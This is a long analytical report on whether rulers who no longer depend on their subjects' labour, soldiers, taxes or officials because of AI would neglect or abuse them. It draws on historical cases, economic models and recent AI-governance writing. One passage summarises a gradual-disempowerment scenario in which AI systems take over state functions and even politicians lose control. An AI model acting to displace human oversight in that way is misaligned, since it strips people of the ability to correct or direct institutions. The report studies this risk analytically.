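# Would rulers who no longer need their subjects because of AI treat them worse?

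## The question, and what rulers have needed from their subjects

Rulers need their subjects to grow food, serve in the army, pay taxes and carry out orders, and political writers have long held that this need limits how badly rulers can treat them. If artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do the work, the fighting and the administration, a government might manage without most of its population, and several recent writers expect the population to suffer as a result. The question is whether rulers who no longer need their subjects because of AI would treat them worse.

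It isn't obvious that rulers who no longer need their subjects would treat them worse. A ruler who needs workers has a reason to keep them alive, but also a reason to tie them to the land or force them to work in mines, and both reasons disappear once the ruler no longer needs them. Rulers may still fear people they have no use for. Need has also never been the only restraint on rulers, since foreign governments, religion and ordinary pity sometimes restrain them too.

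In this report, dependence means a ruler's need for subjects as workers, soldiers, police, taxpayers or officials who carry out orders. Independence means a ruler's ability to get revenue, force and administration without most subjects. A brake is anything that makes it damaging, difficult or unattractive for a ruler to harm or neglect subjects. The report examines the claim that dependence has been an important brake and that AI would remove it.

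### Four kinds of need

Labour's value to those who command it is clearest when labour is scarce. In England, the shortage after the Black Death of 1348 and 1349 gave the surviving labourers more bargaining power, but it also gave the government a motive to coerce them. Increases in labour costs of over 60 per cent were not uncommon, according to the University of Missouri–St. Louis' *Background and Perspectives on the Statute of Laborers*, while the gentry's rents lost value. The crown ordered men and women to work at their customary wages. When that failed, it tried again with the law reproduced in Fordham University's *Statute of Laborers, 1351*, which also failed.

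Soldiers can ask for more than pay. In 1792, while at war with Austria and Prussia, revolutionary France gave the vote to male wage-earners who owned no property. In *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere*, the sociologist Charles Tilly (1995) traces the change largely to the argument that men who might have to die for a government should have a say in choosing it. Women, servants, vagabonds and criminals still had no vote.

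Until the sixteenth century, the English expected their kings to live on the revenues of their own property and to levy taxes only for war. A king who wanted more had to give Parliament a reason. *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) notes that Henry VIII's minister Thomas Cromwell did something new when he drafted tax bills in 1534 and 1540 that gave reasons other than war.

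The need for people who will carry out orders is the easiest to overlook. Before the French Revolution, no European monarch could pay enough officials to reach every village, so kings ruled through local magnates such as the Prussian junkers and the English justices of the peace. These men had wide discretion in their districts, and any of them might side with a rebellion. Later states built real bureaucracies but still could not count on being obeyed. Tilly reports that between 1798 and 1805, at least three in ten conscripts deserted or never turned up in nearly every *département* in the southern half of France.

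### Why need might restrain a ruler

David Hume gave the classic statement of the idea in 1741, in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He wondered at how easily the few govern the many. "Force is always on the side of the governed", he wrote, so a government can rest only on "opinion", by which he meant what people believe about it. They must believe that the government serves the public about as well as any likely replacement would, that those in power have a right to it, and that owners have a right to their property. Hume argued that fear cannot replace these beliefs, because a tyrant can do little by his own strength and people fear him only because they expect others to obey him.

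This dependence protects ordinary subjects less than it first appears to. Hume conceded that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", but the sultan's slave soldiers, the mamluks, and the emperor's bodyguard, the praetorians, had to be willing to follow. The ruler's dependence therefore helped the unarmed majority only so far as the guards took their side. The argument also depends on the fact that one person cannot overpower a multitude without other people's help, which Hume had no reason to doubt. A ruler whose guards were machines would be the first who could do so.

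Tilly supplied a history to go with the theory, in which rulers granted rights out of need rather than generosity. Rulers made war to check their rivals. They took the money and men they needed from the populations under their control, who resisted by anything from foot-dragging to open revolt. Where ordinary people resisted vigorously, Tilly argues, the authorities conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal. After about 1750 armies grew so large that rulers relied less on mercenaries and more on their own people, both for troops and for the taxes to pay them. This bargaining produced citizenship, in which the state and the citizen each hold enforceable rights against the other. Many states created by decolonisation got their weapons and military training from abroad, so their rulers could skip much of the bargaining, and their armies came to overshadow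 every other organisation in the country.

Tilly wrote that his 1985 essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name", and the later article draws mostly on France. He also warned that citizenship does not guarantee democracy, since Mussolini and Hitler emphasized it too. Tilly proposes different conditions for consulting citizens and for protecting them. Binding consultation depends on extensive domestic taxation, as opposed to revenue that the state draws directly from exports. Protection from arbitrary state action depends on civilian control of the army and on alliances between established powerholders and weaker classes. All of these conditions grew partly out of the same military bargaining, so consultation and protection are both linked to the ruler's need for men and money, but consultation is linked to it much more directly. On this account, a ruler who stopped needing taxes could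 stop consulting people long before he began to abuse them.

### The argument applied to automation

In *Four Futures* (2011), Peter Frase, an editor at the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, applied this reasoning to automation. He imagines four societies in which machines do the necessary work. They differ in whether resources are scarce or abundant and whether people live as equals or in a hierarchy. The worst combines scarcity with hierarchy. Frase calls it exterminism, a word he took from the historian E. P. Thompson.

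Frase argues that owners and workers under capitalism have opposed interests but depend on each other, because workers need wages and owners need labour. Once robots can do the work, owners no longer need workers. The majority is then superfluous as well as poor, and the rich fear that it will seize what they have. The rich can share some of their wealth, but Frase expects each concession to invite larger demands, as he thinks employers found at the height of the welfare state. They can retreat behind walls and drones, but those defences may one day fail as long as the poor exist. The remaining option is to kill the poor. Frase expanded the essay into a book in 2016, and Szetela's review quotes its conclusion that once the ruling class can do without their labour, the poor are "merely a danger and an inconvenience".

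The argument depends more on "danger" than on the other word. If the poor could not threaten the rich, the rich would not have this motive for killing them. Scarcity matters too, because buying people off costs little where machines produce plenty. Frase presents his futures as ideal types, not forecasts. The book also raises a possibility that doesn't depend on danger. Oxfam's *Book Review* highlights a comparison Frase borrowed from the economist Wassily Leontief, who in 1983 likened workers to horses after the arrival of the internal combustion engine. The horses threatened nobody, but they were no longer worth keeping.

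Writers on AI have since developed the argument without the class war. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what keeps large institutions responsive to people in the first place. Part of their answer is deliberate action, such as voting. The other part is that institutions cannot run without human work and thought, which is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a state that could. They follow the consequences through three functions of government:

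- Taxes. A state that lives on the output of its citizens has to keep them productive, and so has reason to educate them and leave them room to innovate. As AI systems produce more of the output they also yield more of the revenue, and the state has less to gain from its people's abilities.
- Security forces. A government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population from which its soldiers and police come, or they may overthrow it, or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Automated forces weaken both checks, and AI surveillance may let the state stop a protest before it starts.
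- Law. People write, interpret and enforce the law, and they use their judgement as they do so. If AI systems take over much of this, human discretion shrinks, and the law may become too complicated for citizens to use against the state.

In the milder case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, crime and petty corruption fall and public services improve, but citizens lose their influence over the government. In the extreme case, the state regards people as "potential threats or inconveniences". In some of the paper's scenarios, politicians lose control along with everyone else, which is a different danger from a ruler who keeps control of AI.

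Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) argues that states and companies care about ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can affect who holds power by voting or threatening revolt. A state that taxes a varied economy earns more when its citizens become more productive, so it pays for schools, roads, courts and some kind of safety net, which in turn make citizens richer and harder to ignore. A rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing its people, gets little back from such spending. If AI could do nearly every job better and more cheaply than a person, the series argues, companies would stop hiring, and governments would draw their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use their systems. Spending on people would no longer pay for itself. People without earnings would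 have nothing to bargain with and would live, at best, on charity.

Drago and Laine acknowledge that oil states vary widely in how they treat their people, but they expect AI to make rulers even less dependent on their subjects than oil does. They argue that an oil state still needs people to manage the industry, staff the ministries and carry the guns, while AI and robots could replace people in all three roles. Oil states also have a long-term reason to build an economy that employs their citizens, because oil runs out and the world may stop wanting it, whereas AI does not run out and keeps improving. They also note that some Gulf monarchies built welfare states because they feared an uprising, but think a government with AI surveillance could spot nearly every serious threat and use cheap autonomous drones to defeat an armed one.

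Technology also changed whom rulers needed in the ancient world. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine cite research on the metals used in early warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could carry bronze weapons, and they dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and as mass infantry replaced the charioteers, power spread and economic inequality fell. AI would concentrate power again, and more than bronze did, because rulers in the Bronze Age still needed people to fight for them.

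Drago and Laine write that cultures and institutions have a great deal of inertia, and that an incentive to move in some direction does not mean a society will. The comparison with oil also assumes that AI would replace nearly everyone a ruler needs. A ruler who still needed a few thousand engineers and officers would depend on them as emperors depended on the praetorians in Hume's example. How close any government has come to doing without such people has to be measured.

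### Neglect and active cruelty

All these writers think ordinary people would lose their leverage over the powerful, but they differ over what the powerful would do next. Frase's elite eventually kills people, while the governments Drago and Laine describe stop paying for schools and welfare and leave people to fend for themselves. A reviewer of Frase's book in Commonweal wrote that his exterminist scenario could lead to systematic killing, but that "malign neglect is virtually guaranteed".

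Neglect means letting people suffer or die from preventable causes when the state could help at bearable cost. Active cruelty means killing, torture, imprisonment, forced labour or deliberate starvation by the state or someone acting for it. Hunger can result from neglect, as when a government fails to send grain to a starving province, or from active cruelty, as when it seizes the province's grain to starve it.

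Independence could change either cruelty or neglect without changing the other, or move them in opposite directions. Suppose a ruler forces people to work in a copper mine and keeps a clinic open so that they stay fit. If robots replace the miners, the ruler no longer needs the forced labour or the clinic, so cruelty falls and neglect rises. Suppose instead that a ruler hates a religious minority but leaves it alone because the police have cousins in it and would refuse to round it up. If robots replace the police, cruelty rises, but clinics in the rest of the country may stay open.

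Neglect takes hardly any effort, since a ruler who loses interest in people only has to stop paying for them. Cruelty takes a motive and somebody, or something, to carry it out. A ruler who no longer needs subjects has fewer motives for cruelty, above all because there is no need to extract labour or taxes, but also no longer relies on human agents who might refuse to carry it out. We can't settle which change matters more by reasoning about incentives. Neglect isn't certain either, because if AI makes a country very rich, keeping people fed and healthy takes a smaller share of its wealth, and even a ruler with only a little goodwill might go on paying.

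The first step is therefore to turn the argument into predictions that evidence could contradict, with separate predictions for neglect and for cruelty. The second is to examine the premise by asking how independent a ruler with AI would really be. The historical comparisons are with rulers who lived on oil, and with peoples whose labour the state either wanted or could do without. Famine is the natural test for neglect, because of the well-known claim that governments answerable to voters and a free press prevent it. For active cruelty, the most informative cases are those in which the victims posed no threat. Some restraints might remain even when rulers no longer depend on their subjects, and these also need testing: pressure from outside the country, and the ruler's own conscience, belief in a right to rule and sense of duty towards subjects. The final step, which depends on all the others,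 is to judge whether indifference would replace deliberate cruelty as the main cause of suffering.

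## Turning the claim into predictions that evidence can test

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, makes the usual claim in its simplest form, which is that a state loses its incentive to look after its citizens if it taxes AI instead of workers. This version assumes that people benefit when a ruler needs them. But Russian serfs were unfree because landowners needed them badly.

### Need as a reason to coerce

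From the second half of the fifteenth century, Moscow fought wars that taxes could not pay for. It gave its soldiers land instead and expected them to live off the peasants who farmed it. But land was plentiful and peasants were scarce. Peasants who disliked their terms could move to a rival estate or to newly conquered country along the Volga, so landowners had to bid against each other for labour, which left the landowners little to live on. The government gradually took away the peasants' right to move, turning them from free people before 1550 into serfs a hundred years later. In *The Causes of Slavery*, the economist Evsey Domar (1969) drew a general rule from this history: free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work cannot all exist together, though any two can.

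The same reasoning explains how serfdom might end. If the population keeps growing and techniques stay the same, the amount each extra worker adds to the harvest falls towards what a worker needs to survive. A free labourer then costs hardly more than a serf and gives less trouble, so owning people becomes "pointless". The serfs, in Domar's words, "become free provided they stay poor". Domar was writing about crowded land, but a machine that did the peasant's work more cheaply would reduce the value of the peasant's labour in much the same way. On this theory, coercion would end but poverty would remain, and could get worse, because Domar's freed peasants still earned enough to live on and people replaced by AI might not.

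Domar admitted that he could not explain when a government will take the landowners' side. Unless it does, free land produces family farms, as in the American North. England after the Black Death was also hard for him to explain, since labour became scarce but serfdom did not return. He guessed that the landowners were divided, because those who had lost the most peasants wanted other landowners' peasants to be free to move. He also considered a switch to sheep, which need few workers, but the wool figures he found did not support it. According to VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, Postan, and later North and Thomas, argued the opposite of Domar's view, that scarcity weakened serfdom because peasants could move to holdings the plague had left vacant.

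Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model in which both sides can be right. An employer decides how much to spend on "guns", which include guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favor the employer. The employer then offers a worker a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. A worker who refuses gets whatever life elsewhere offers (the outside option), minus the harm the guns do. A worker who accepts chooses a level of effort, *a*, which is also the probability that the work succeeds.

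Guns make refusal more painful, so the employer can offer a lower wage. But the employer pays the wage only when the work succeeds, so the saving is worth more when the worker tries harder. If *g* is the quantity of guns and *ηχ(g)* is their cost, the employer goes on buying until

*ηχ′(g) = a*

The left side is the cost of one more unit of guns, and the right side is the chance of having to pay the wage that this unit reduces. Employers therefore use less force when workers have better alternatives or force costs more. They use more force when the work is more productive or its product sells for more, so a coerced worker is better off with a less productive employer.

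Scarce labour encourages coercion by raising the price of what workers produce, but it also discourages coercion by improving their alternatives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the alternatives mattered more in western Europe after the Black Death. Serfdom spread in eastern Europe, where the population fell while western demand for the region's farm produce was high and there were few strong towns to run to.

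AI would change nearly every quantity in this model. It would make human work less valuable, which reduces the motive for coercion, but it would also leave workers with worse alternatives and could make guards cheaper, both of which encourage coercion. Coercion might therefore rise for a time and disappear only when no human work was worth forcing people to do. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines transformative AI as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, and notes that physical work may take longer to automate than mental work. If so, miners and farm workers would stay valuable to a ruler after clerks no longer were, and the clerks would then compete for manual jobs, making it harder for miners to leave.

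### What happened when cotton failed

The value of labour in the American South fell suddenly when the boll weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton, arrived. The weevil entered Texas in 1892 and had crossed most of the cotton country by the early 1920s. It spread largely with the wind, so its arrival in a county had little to do with local politics. Most Black families in the region worked on land owned by white planters.

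Muller and Schrage (2021), in *The Political Economy of Incarceration in the Cotton South, 1910–1925*, found that by destroying cotton crops, the boll weevil raised the rate at which Georgia's prisons admitted Black people for property crimes by more than a third. Homicide admissions and white admissions barely changed. Before the weevil came, planters had kept useful workers out of prison by speaking for them in court, settling thefts privately or paying their fines. A worker whose fine a planter had paid was then bound to work for that planter. With less cotton to pick, planters had less reason to protect workers. Some of the increase may have come from hungry people stealing, and without records of crime Muller and Schrage could not separate the two causes.

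Mob violence, by contrast, fell. Feigenbaum, Mazumder and Smith (2020), in *When Coercive Economies Fail*, studied the whole cotton South and found that the weevil reduced lynchings of Black people in the average county by about 0.04 per year, roughly equal to the average rate across the whole sample. The fall became clear only about five years after the weevil arrived. They argue that Black workers were leaving for the North, so white southerners who wanted to keep the rest had to treat them less brutally. If so, white southerners' need for labor protected Black workers only because those workers could leave.

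Neither result transfers easily to AI. Georgia's planters could not hire convicts from the state, and Muller and Schrage warn that the effect depends on such rules. The migrants in the other study could go to northern employers, but if AI replaced workers everywhere, workers would have no other employers to go to. The link between failing cotton crops and less violence is also uncertain, because older research, which Feigenbaum and colleagues acknowledge, found that lynchings rose when the price of cotton was low.

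### A model of the ruler's choice

A small model helps to keep these effects apart. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a ruler considers each subject separately and weighs the following, all in the same units per year:

- *Y*, what the person yields in work, taxes or service
- *U*, the cost of decent upkeep, including wages, schooling and medicine
- *T*, the threat, meaning the damage the ruler expects if the person is left poor and unguarded
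- *K*, the cost of killing or expelling the person, including any trouble with soldiers who refuse or foreigners who retaliate
- *L*, the land or other resources that this would free
- *R*, the ruler's regard for the person, which is negative if the ruler hates them

Forced labour adds *M*, the cost of a bare ration, and *G*, the cost of guards. The ruler picks whichever of these is largest:

- Provide: *Y − U + R*
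- Exploit: *Y − M − G*
- Neglect: *−T*
- Kill or expel: *L − K − R*

The model assumes that people who live decently do not rebel and that guards can contain those who do forced labour. It also assumes that forced workers produce as much as willing ones, which is doubtful for skilled work. One reason coercion is rare in such work, according to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, is that people avoid learning skills that would make them more valuable to an employer who uses force.

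The ruler's choice depends mainly on three comparisons. The ruler exploits instead of providing when *U − M* is greater than *G + R*, meaning that the saving on upkeep exceeds the cost of guards plus any regard. Yield doesn't affect this comparison, so a worker who produces a lot is no safer from forced labour than one who produces little. The ruler provides instead of neglecting when *Y + T + R* is greater than *U*. Yield is only one of the three reasons to pay for someone's upkeep, and threat and regard may be enough without it. The ruler kills instead of neglecting when *L + T − R* is greater than *K*. Threat is therefore a reason to kill people as well as a reason to provide for them. Land is also a reason to kill, and it is central to Esteban, Morelli and Rohner's formal model of mass killing, which this report discusses with the oil states.

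The rows below give the ruler's payoffs for a farm worker with *Y* = 10, *U* = 6, *T* = 2, *K* = 5, *L* = 1, *R* = 1, *M* = 2 and *G* = 2. The first row is before AI, and in every other row the yield is zero. With cheaper care, *U* falls to 2 and *M* to 1. With cheaper violence, *K* and *G* both fall to 1. With no threat, *T* is zero.

| Case | Provide | Exploit | Neglect | Kill or expel | Ruler's choice |
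|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5 | 6 | −2 | −5 | Exploit |
| Yield falls to zero | −5 | −4 | −2 | −5 | Neglect |
| Zero yield, cheaper care | −1 | −3 | −2 | −5 | Provide |
| Zero yield, cheaper violence | −5 | −3 | −2 | −1 | Kill or expel |
| Zero yield, no threat | −5 | −4 | 0 | −5 | Neglect |
| All three changes | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | Neglect |
| All three, and more regard (*R* = 3) | 1 | −2 | 0 | −3 | Provide |
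| All three, and hatred (*R* = −2) | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | Kill or expel |

When only the yield changes, the ruler stops forcing subjects to work and neglects them instead. Workers who can survive alone are then better off, but the others die. AI is unlikely to change only the yield, though. It could also make medicine, food, surveillance and armed force cheaper. These changes push the ruler in different directions, so the net effect of AI could be better or worse treatment. In the last three rows, everything practical has become cheap or harmless, and modest differences in the ruler's feelings decide who lives. The section on conscience discusses whether a ruler with little goodwill would really provide care because it is cheap.

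In the model, a ruler could still force people to work even if their labour yields nothing. If *T* is greater than *M + G*, the ruler would rather hold people in an internment camp than leave them free.

The model's main weakness is that it treats each person in isolation. It therefore misses the threat that ten thousand dissidents might pose together, even though one alone poses none. It also leaves out family ties. States already support many pensioners who give them nothing in return, but a pensioner may have a daughter who pays taxes and a grandson in the army, and both would resent seeing her starve. If AI replaced the daughter and the grandson too, the pensioner would lose that indirect protection.

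### Whose support the ruler still needs

Unlike the ruler in the model, every real ruler has had to answer to someone. Selectorate theory, which the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith developed with two colleagues, begins with the people who keep a leader in office. The "selectorate" is everyone with a real say in choosing the leader. The "winning coalition" is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. In a directly elected presidency, the selectorate is practically all adults and the coalition is half of them, while under a military junta the coalition may be a handful of officers.

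Leaders reward their coalitions with private goods, such as contracts and luxuries, which only members receive, and with public goods, such as defence or clean air, which everyone receives. Private goods cost more with each extra member, so leaders with large coalitions rely more on public goods. People outside the coalition get public goods at most, so any good treatment they receive is largely a by-product of the ruler looking after the coalition.

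Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, added the danger of revolt. A leader can respond by providing more public goods, so that fewer people want to rebel, or by suppressing the public goods that help rebels organise, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. Suppression also makes people less productive. That hurts a leader who depends on taxes, but does little harm to one with "free resources" such as oil or foreign aid, which need little work from citizens. Revenue from AI would also be a free resource in this sense.

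They tested this on about a hundred countries between 1972 and 1994. Where unrest was growing and coalitions were smallest, extra oil revenue or aid worth 10 per cent of national income lowered an index of core public goods five years later by about a fifth of a standard deviation. In countries with the largest coalitions, it made no significant difference. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that non-tax revenue worth 10 per cent of national income also cuts a small-coalition leader's risk of removal by around half.

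However, the index is a poor measure of neglect. It combines civil liberties, radios per head, large strikes and whether the government reported its tax revenue, so it measures how easily people can organise and leaves out whether they have food or clinics. The theory implies that free revenue should matter only when unrest is growing, but the estimated effect of oil alone was slightly larger where unrest was falling. Oil and aid together had no significant effect there. The finding that free revenue goes with less freedom under narrow regimes is therefore better supported than the explanation that fear of revolt causes it.

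The theory implies that losing economic value to AI need not hurt people who can still vote a government out. The greater danger is that the coalition shrinks. If machines could replace army officers, for example, a leader would have fewer people to satisfy. Under the theory, leaders usually want a smaller coalition, though a leader who has headed off a revolt by providing more public goods may gain from enlarging it.

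### If AI reduces the threat

An older idea is that the rich share because they fear revolt. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) adopts Acemoglu and Robinson's version, in which the fear passes, so a promise made during a crisis is not credible afterwards unless institutions such as the vote or constitutional social rights secure it. If surveillance permanently prevented revolts, rulers would have no reason to make new concessions, and the old ones would last only as long as those institutions did.

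China's Golden Shield Project offers some evidence about what happens when surveillance improves. It gave the police population databases, identity tracking, internet monitoring and later street cameras, and it reached different counties at different times. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) compared counties that had a completed system with those that did not. Counties with the system spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, spent less on welfare and provided fewer public goods.

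Xu argues that dictators normally cannot tell radical opponents from moderate ones, because both hide their opinions. They therefore spend money on everyone to keep the moderates from joining the radicals. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, dictators can save money by arresting them and spending less on everyone else. In the decision model, the same technology makes the dangerous few easier to repress and lowers the threat from everyone else, so active cruelty toward the few and neglect of the rest both increase. The authorities may have installed the system first where they expected trouble, which would exaggerate the effect, though Xu's results held up in several checks for this. He limits the theory to stable dictatorships that do not depend on income from oil or similar sources, so it would not cover a ruler who depended on AI revenue.

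Theorists disagree about whether surveillance reduces the threat. Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model technology that can help protesters as well as the state, and still find that it may strengthen a dictator by making many kinds of abuse easier. Nandong, in *State surveillance and collective dissent*, finds that surveillance can frighten people into silence but can also stimulate dissent by giving citizens with access to public information a chance to coordinate.

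### The rival predictions

Several of the predictions below could be true at once, since a ruler may neglect one group and kill another. A fair test compares states of similar wealth, because a rich state can more easily afford to keep people alive than a poor one, whatever its rulers think of them.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Need prevents neglect | Oil states let more people die of preventable causes than equally rich states that live on taxes | Oil states keep their people just as healthy |
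| Need causes coercion | Forced labour shrinks as the work loses value | States keep forcing captives to work even when the output does not cover the cost of guarding them |
| Need prevents killing | States spare people whose labour they want and kill more readily those whose labour they do not | A state destroys workers it badly needs, or leaves people it does not need in peace for generations |
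| Threat or land causes killing | Killing follows rebellion, or a wish for the victims' land | A state kills large numbers of people who threaten nobody and own little |
| Threat pays for welfare | Rulers spend more when they fear revolt and less when surveillance makes them safe | Rulers who face no plausible revolt go on paying for food and clinics |
| The size of the coalition decides | Unearned revenue harms ordinary people under a junta but not under an elected government | Elected governments with unearned revenue neglect their people as much as juntas do |
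| The ruler's regard decides | Equally independent rulers treat people very differently, depending on what they believe and whom they hate | Equally independent rulers with opposite beliefs treat people alike |

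## Checking how independent of people a ruler with AI would be

These predictions apply to AI only if it frees rulers from their subjects. By late 2026 it had not done so anywhere, though some governments had announced plans in that direction. Progress towards such independence is hard to judge because the obvious measures are shares, such as the share of revenue that comes from wages or the share of officials that software could replace. Shares work reasonably well for taxes, since a treasury that loses a tenth of its taxpayers loses roughly a tenth of its income, but they work badly for force and administration. If software does 99 per cent of the work of arresting someone, whoever does the rest can still prevent the arrest by refusing.

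### Taxes and work

In fiscal year 2024, the United States federal government got about 84 per cent of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, and about 11 per cent from taxes on company profits. Most other rich countries also heavily tax people's spending, which depends on their earnings.

A ruler who meant to neglect people would not have to replace all that money, because much of a rich state's budget pays for their pensions, medical care and schools. American company taxes in 2024 came to roughly three-fifths of the defence budget. But those companies sell to people who earn wages, so their profits would also shrink if wages disappeared, unless they could sell to each other, to the state or abroad. A ruler is fiscally independent if the revenue left when households earn nothing from work would still cover the army, the police, the administration and the supporters the ruler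 has to keep content. No large economy was near that point in 2026, and the governments that came closest relied on oil revenue.

To become independent of people through AI, a ruler also needs access to AI profits. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. All three are American. A government with no such companies to tax could lose revenue from wage taxes and gain little from AI, leaving it poorer but still dependent on its people.

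Workers receive roughly half of the world's income. A fall in that share would show that they were losing bargaining power, but not that a ruler could manage without them. Lorry drivers earn a tiny part of national income, yet the shops would be empty within days if they all stopped work. A more direct test is how long supplies of food, water and electricity would last if most people stayed at home. AI now does a good deal of programming and office work, but people still do most of the lorry driving, fruit picking and power line repairs. A ruler would be completely independent of people only if machines did these jobs and also built and repaired one another.

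This threshold, too, is lower for a ruler who doesn't care about most people, because feeding and housing a small elite takes far less work than supplying a whole country. Machines might be able to support the ruler and the ruler's friends even if they couldn't support everyone.

### Soldiers and police

*autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016), a post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, applies selectorate theory to robots. It argues that a leader who could oppress the winning coalition cheaply and reliably would not have to reward it, and so would have a strong incentive to acquire machines to do the oppressing.

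Armies have since acquired many such machines but kept their soldiers. Russia used drones on a huge scale in Ukraine, but in 2024 and 2025 it still recruited hundreds of thousands of men a year and paid them large signing bonuses. Policing also depends on people to make arrests. Lian (2026) writes in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing", because the regime's henchmen can still shirk, defect or disobey.

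Even identifying opponents is difficult. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system watches 50 million adults, of whom 5,000 are plotting against the government. If it detects 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it produces 4,950 correct alerts and about 500,000 false ones. Somebody has to sort through them, or the police have to arrest half a million harmless people. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 before even half the alerts were correct.

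*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes how such mistakes affect a regime. False alarms create grievances, overload the security services and show people that obedience will not keep them safe. If engineers tune the system to produce fewer false alarms, it misses more real opponents, and the ruler may feel secure while they organise out of sight. Letting the algorithm act more freely increases speed and coverage but leaves fewer people to catch its errors. These problems give the ruler reasons to keep human police. But a ruler who no longer feared the grievances would have little reason to correct the mistakes, which is a further danger for subjects.

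A ruler's opponents can use AI too. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, accept that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but argue that it also helps activists organise and makes corruption much harder to hide. A ruler might therefore need fewer police per opponent but face more opponents.

Automation can weaken the risk of refusal long before it replaces the last police officer. Suppose that an order to fire on a crowd fails if any one of the *n* people needed to carry it out refuses, and that each of them refuses independently with a probability of 1 per cent. The order then succeeds with probability

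*0.99ⁿ*

That comes to 37 per cent when the order needs a hundred people and 90 per cent when it needs ten. Real units behave somewhat differently, because officers can replace a few refusers and soldiers take courage from each other's refusals. Still, the number of people who must agree before the state can hurt someone is a better measure of this kind of dependence than the size of the police force. To be completely independent, a ruler would need machines that could find, arrest, guard and if necessary kill people without anyone else's agreement.

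### Officials

Capable subordinates have long been a threat to dictators, because a general who wins wars is also well placed to start a coup. Dictators therefore tend to promote people who are loyal but mediocre, and their governments make worse decisions as a result. Repression aggravates this, because a dictator with many victims has more to lose by falling and so values loyalty even more. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an article on the problem that he wrote for *Foreign Affairs* with Bruce Schneier, a security expert. They argue that dictators can address the problem by using AI either to watch their subordinates more closely or to replace them.

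China's Zero Trust system monitored officials by comparing records from more than 150 government databases, and it flagged 8,700 of them for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments found this intolerable. They began withdrawing the system in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored, which shows that the state needed officials' consent even to monitor them.

Replacing people with AI appeals to rulers. Margarita Simonyan, head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its news anchors are not real people, and that these anchors need no salary and will not get arrested. They also will not protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did soon after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when she walked onto a live Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister told a forum in Moscow that AI could replace half of the country's officials,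 "maybe slightly more". Gunitsky also cites the United Arab Emirates, whose prime minister announced in 2026 that AI agents working on their own would run half of the federal government's operations within two years.

These are announcements, and "half" could mean several things. Renewing driving licences may be a large part of a government's work, but officials have rarely protected anyone by refusing to renew one. It matters more whether people still draft detention orders, keep the lists of suspects and decide which district gets the vaccine. The share of work automated doesn't show this, because a government could automate nine-tenths of its paperwork and leave all these decisions to people, or automate very little but start with the lists of suspects.

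Surveillance can also let a ruler rely less on officials' willingness to cooperate, even if the ruler still needs their work just as much. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects autocrats with AI surveillance to root out bureaucrats who deliberately work slowly, leak or refuse to cooperate, unless democracies create new legal defences. This change would not show up in the number of officials.

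### The engineers and the foreign suppliers

Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that a dictator can escape unreliable people by automating the state. AI systems need engineers and data scientists to build, maintain and retrain them, and the dictator cannot judge such technical work. He therefore ends up depending on a smaller group of unreliable people who are harder to supervise. They call this group the "new digital praetorians", after Hume's example of the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguard, which auctioned off the empire in the second century.

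These engineers have power because they control what the ruler sees. They decide which information the system passes on and which threats it flags, and they can adjust the algorithms that select what to censor and whom to arrest, without anyone in the palace noticing. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A later ruler might rely on intercepted messages sorted by software, face recognition and regional reports gathered on a screen. Engineers who had made a deal with a rebel could delay the alerts by a few hours. The praetorians likewise replaced Nero by abandoning him for a rival, without having to kill him.

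When IT specialists began to leave Russia in February 2022, the Kremlin tried to keep them by deferring their conscription, exempting their firms from taxes and subsidising their mortgages. When it mobilised reservists seven months later, it exempted IT workers. A regime may need only a few engineers for an AI system, but it cannot tell in advance which ones it will need or train new ones quickly, so it has to keep the whole workforce.

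Most autocracies cannot build the best AI systems, and even in China the companies that do so are private. The other autocracies have to rent these systems from abroad, so the people they rely on to stay in power will be foreigners. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre that OpenAI is building with the Emirates in Abu Dhabi. Gunitsky points out that Washington has shown it can cut off access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

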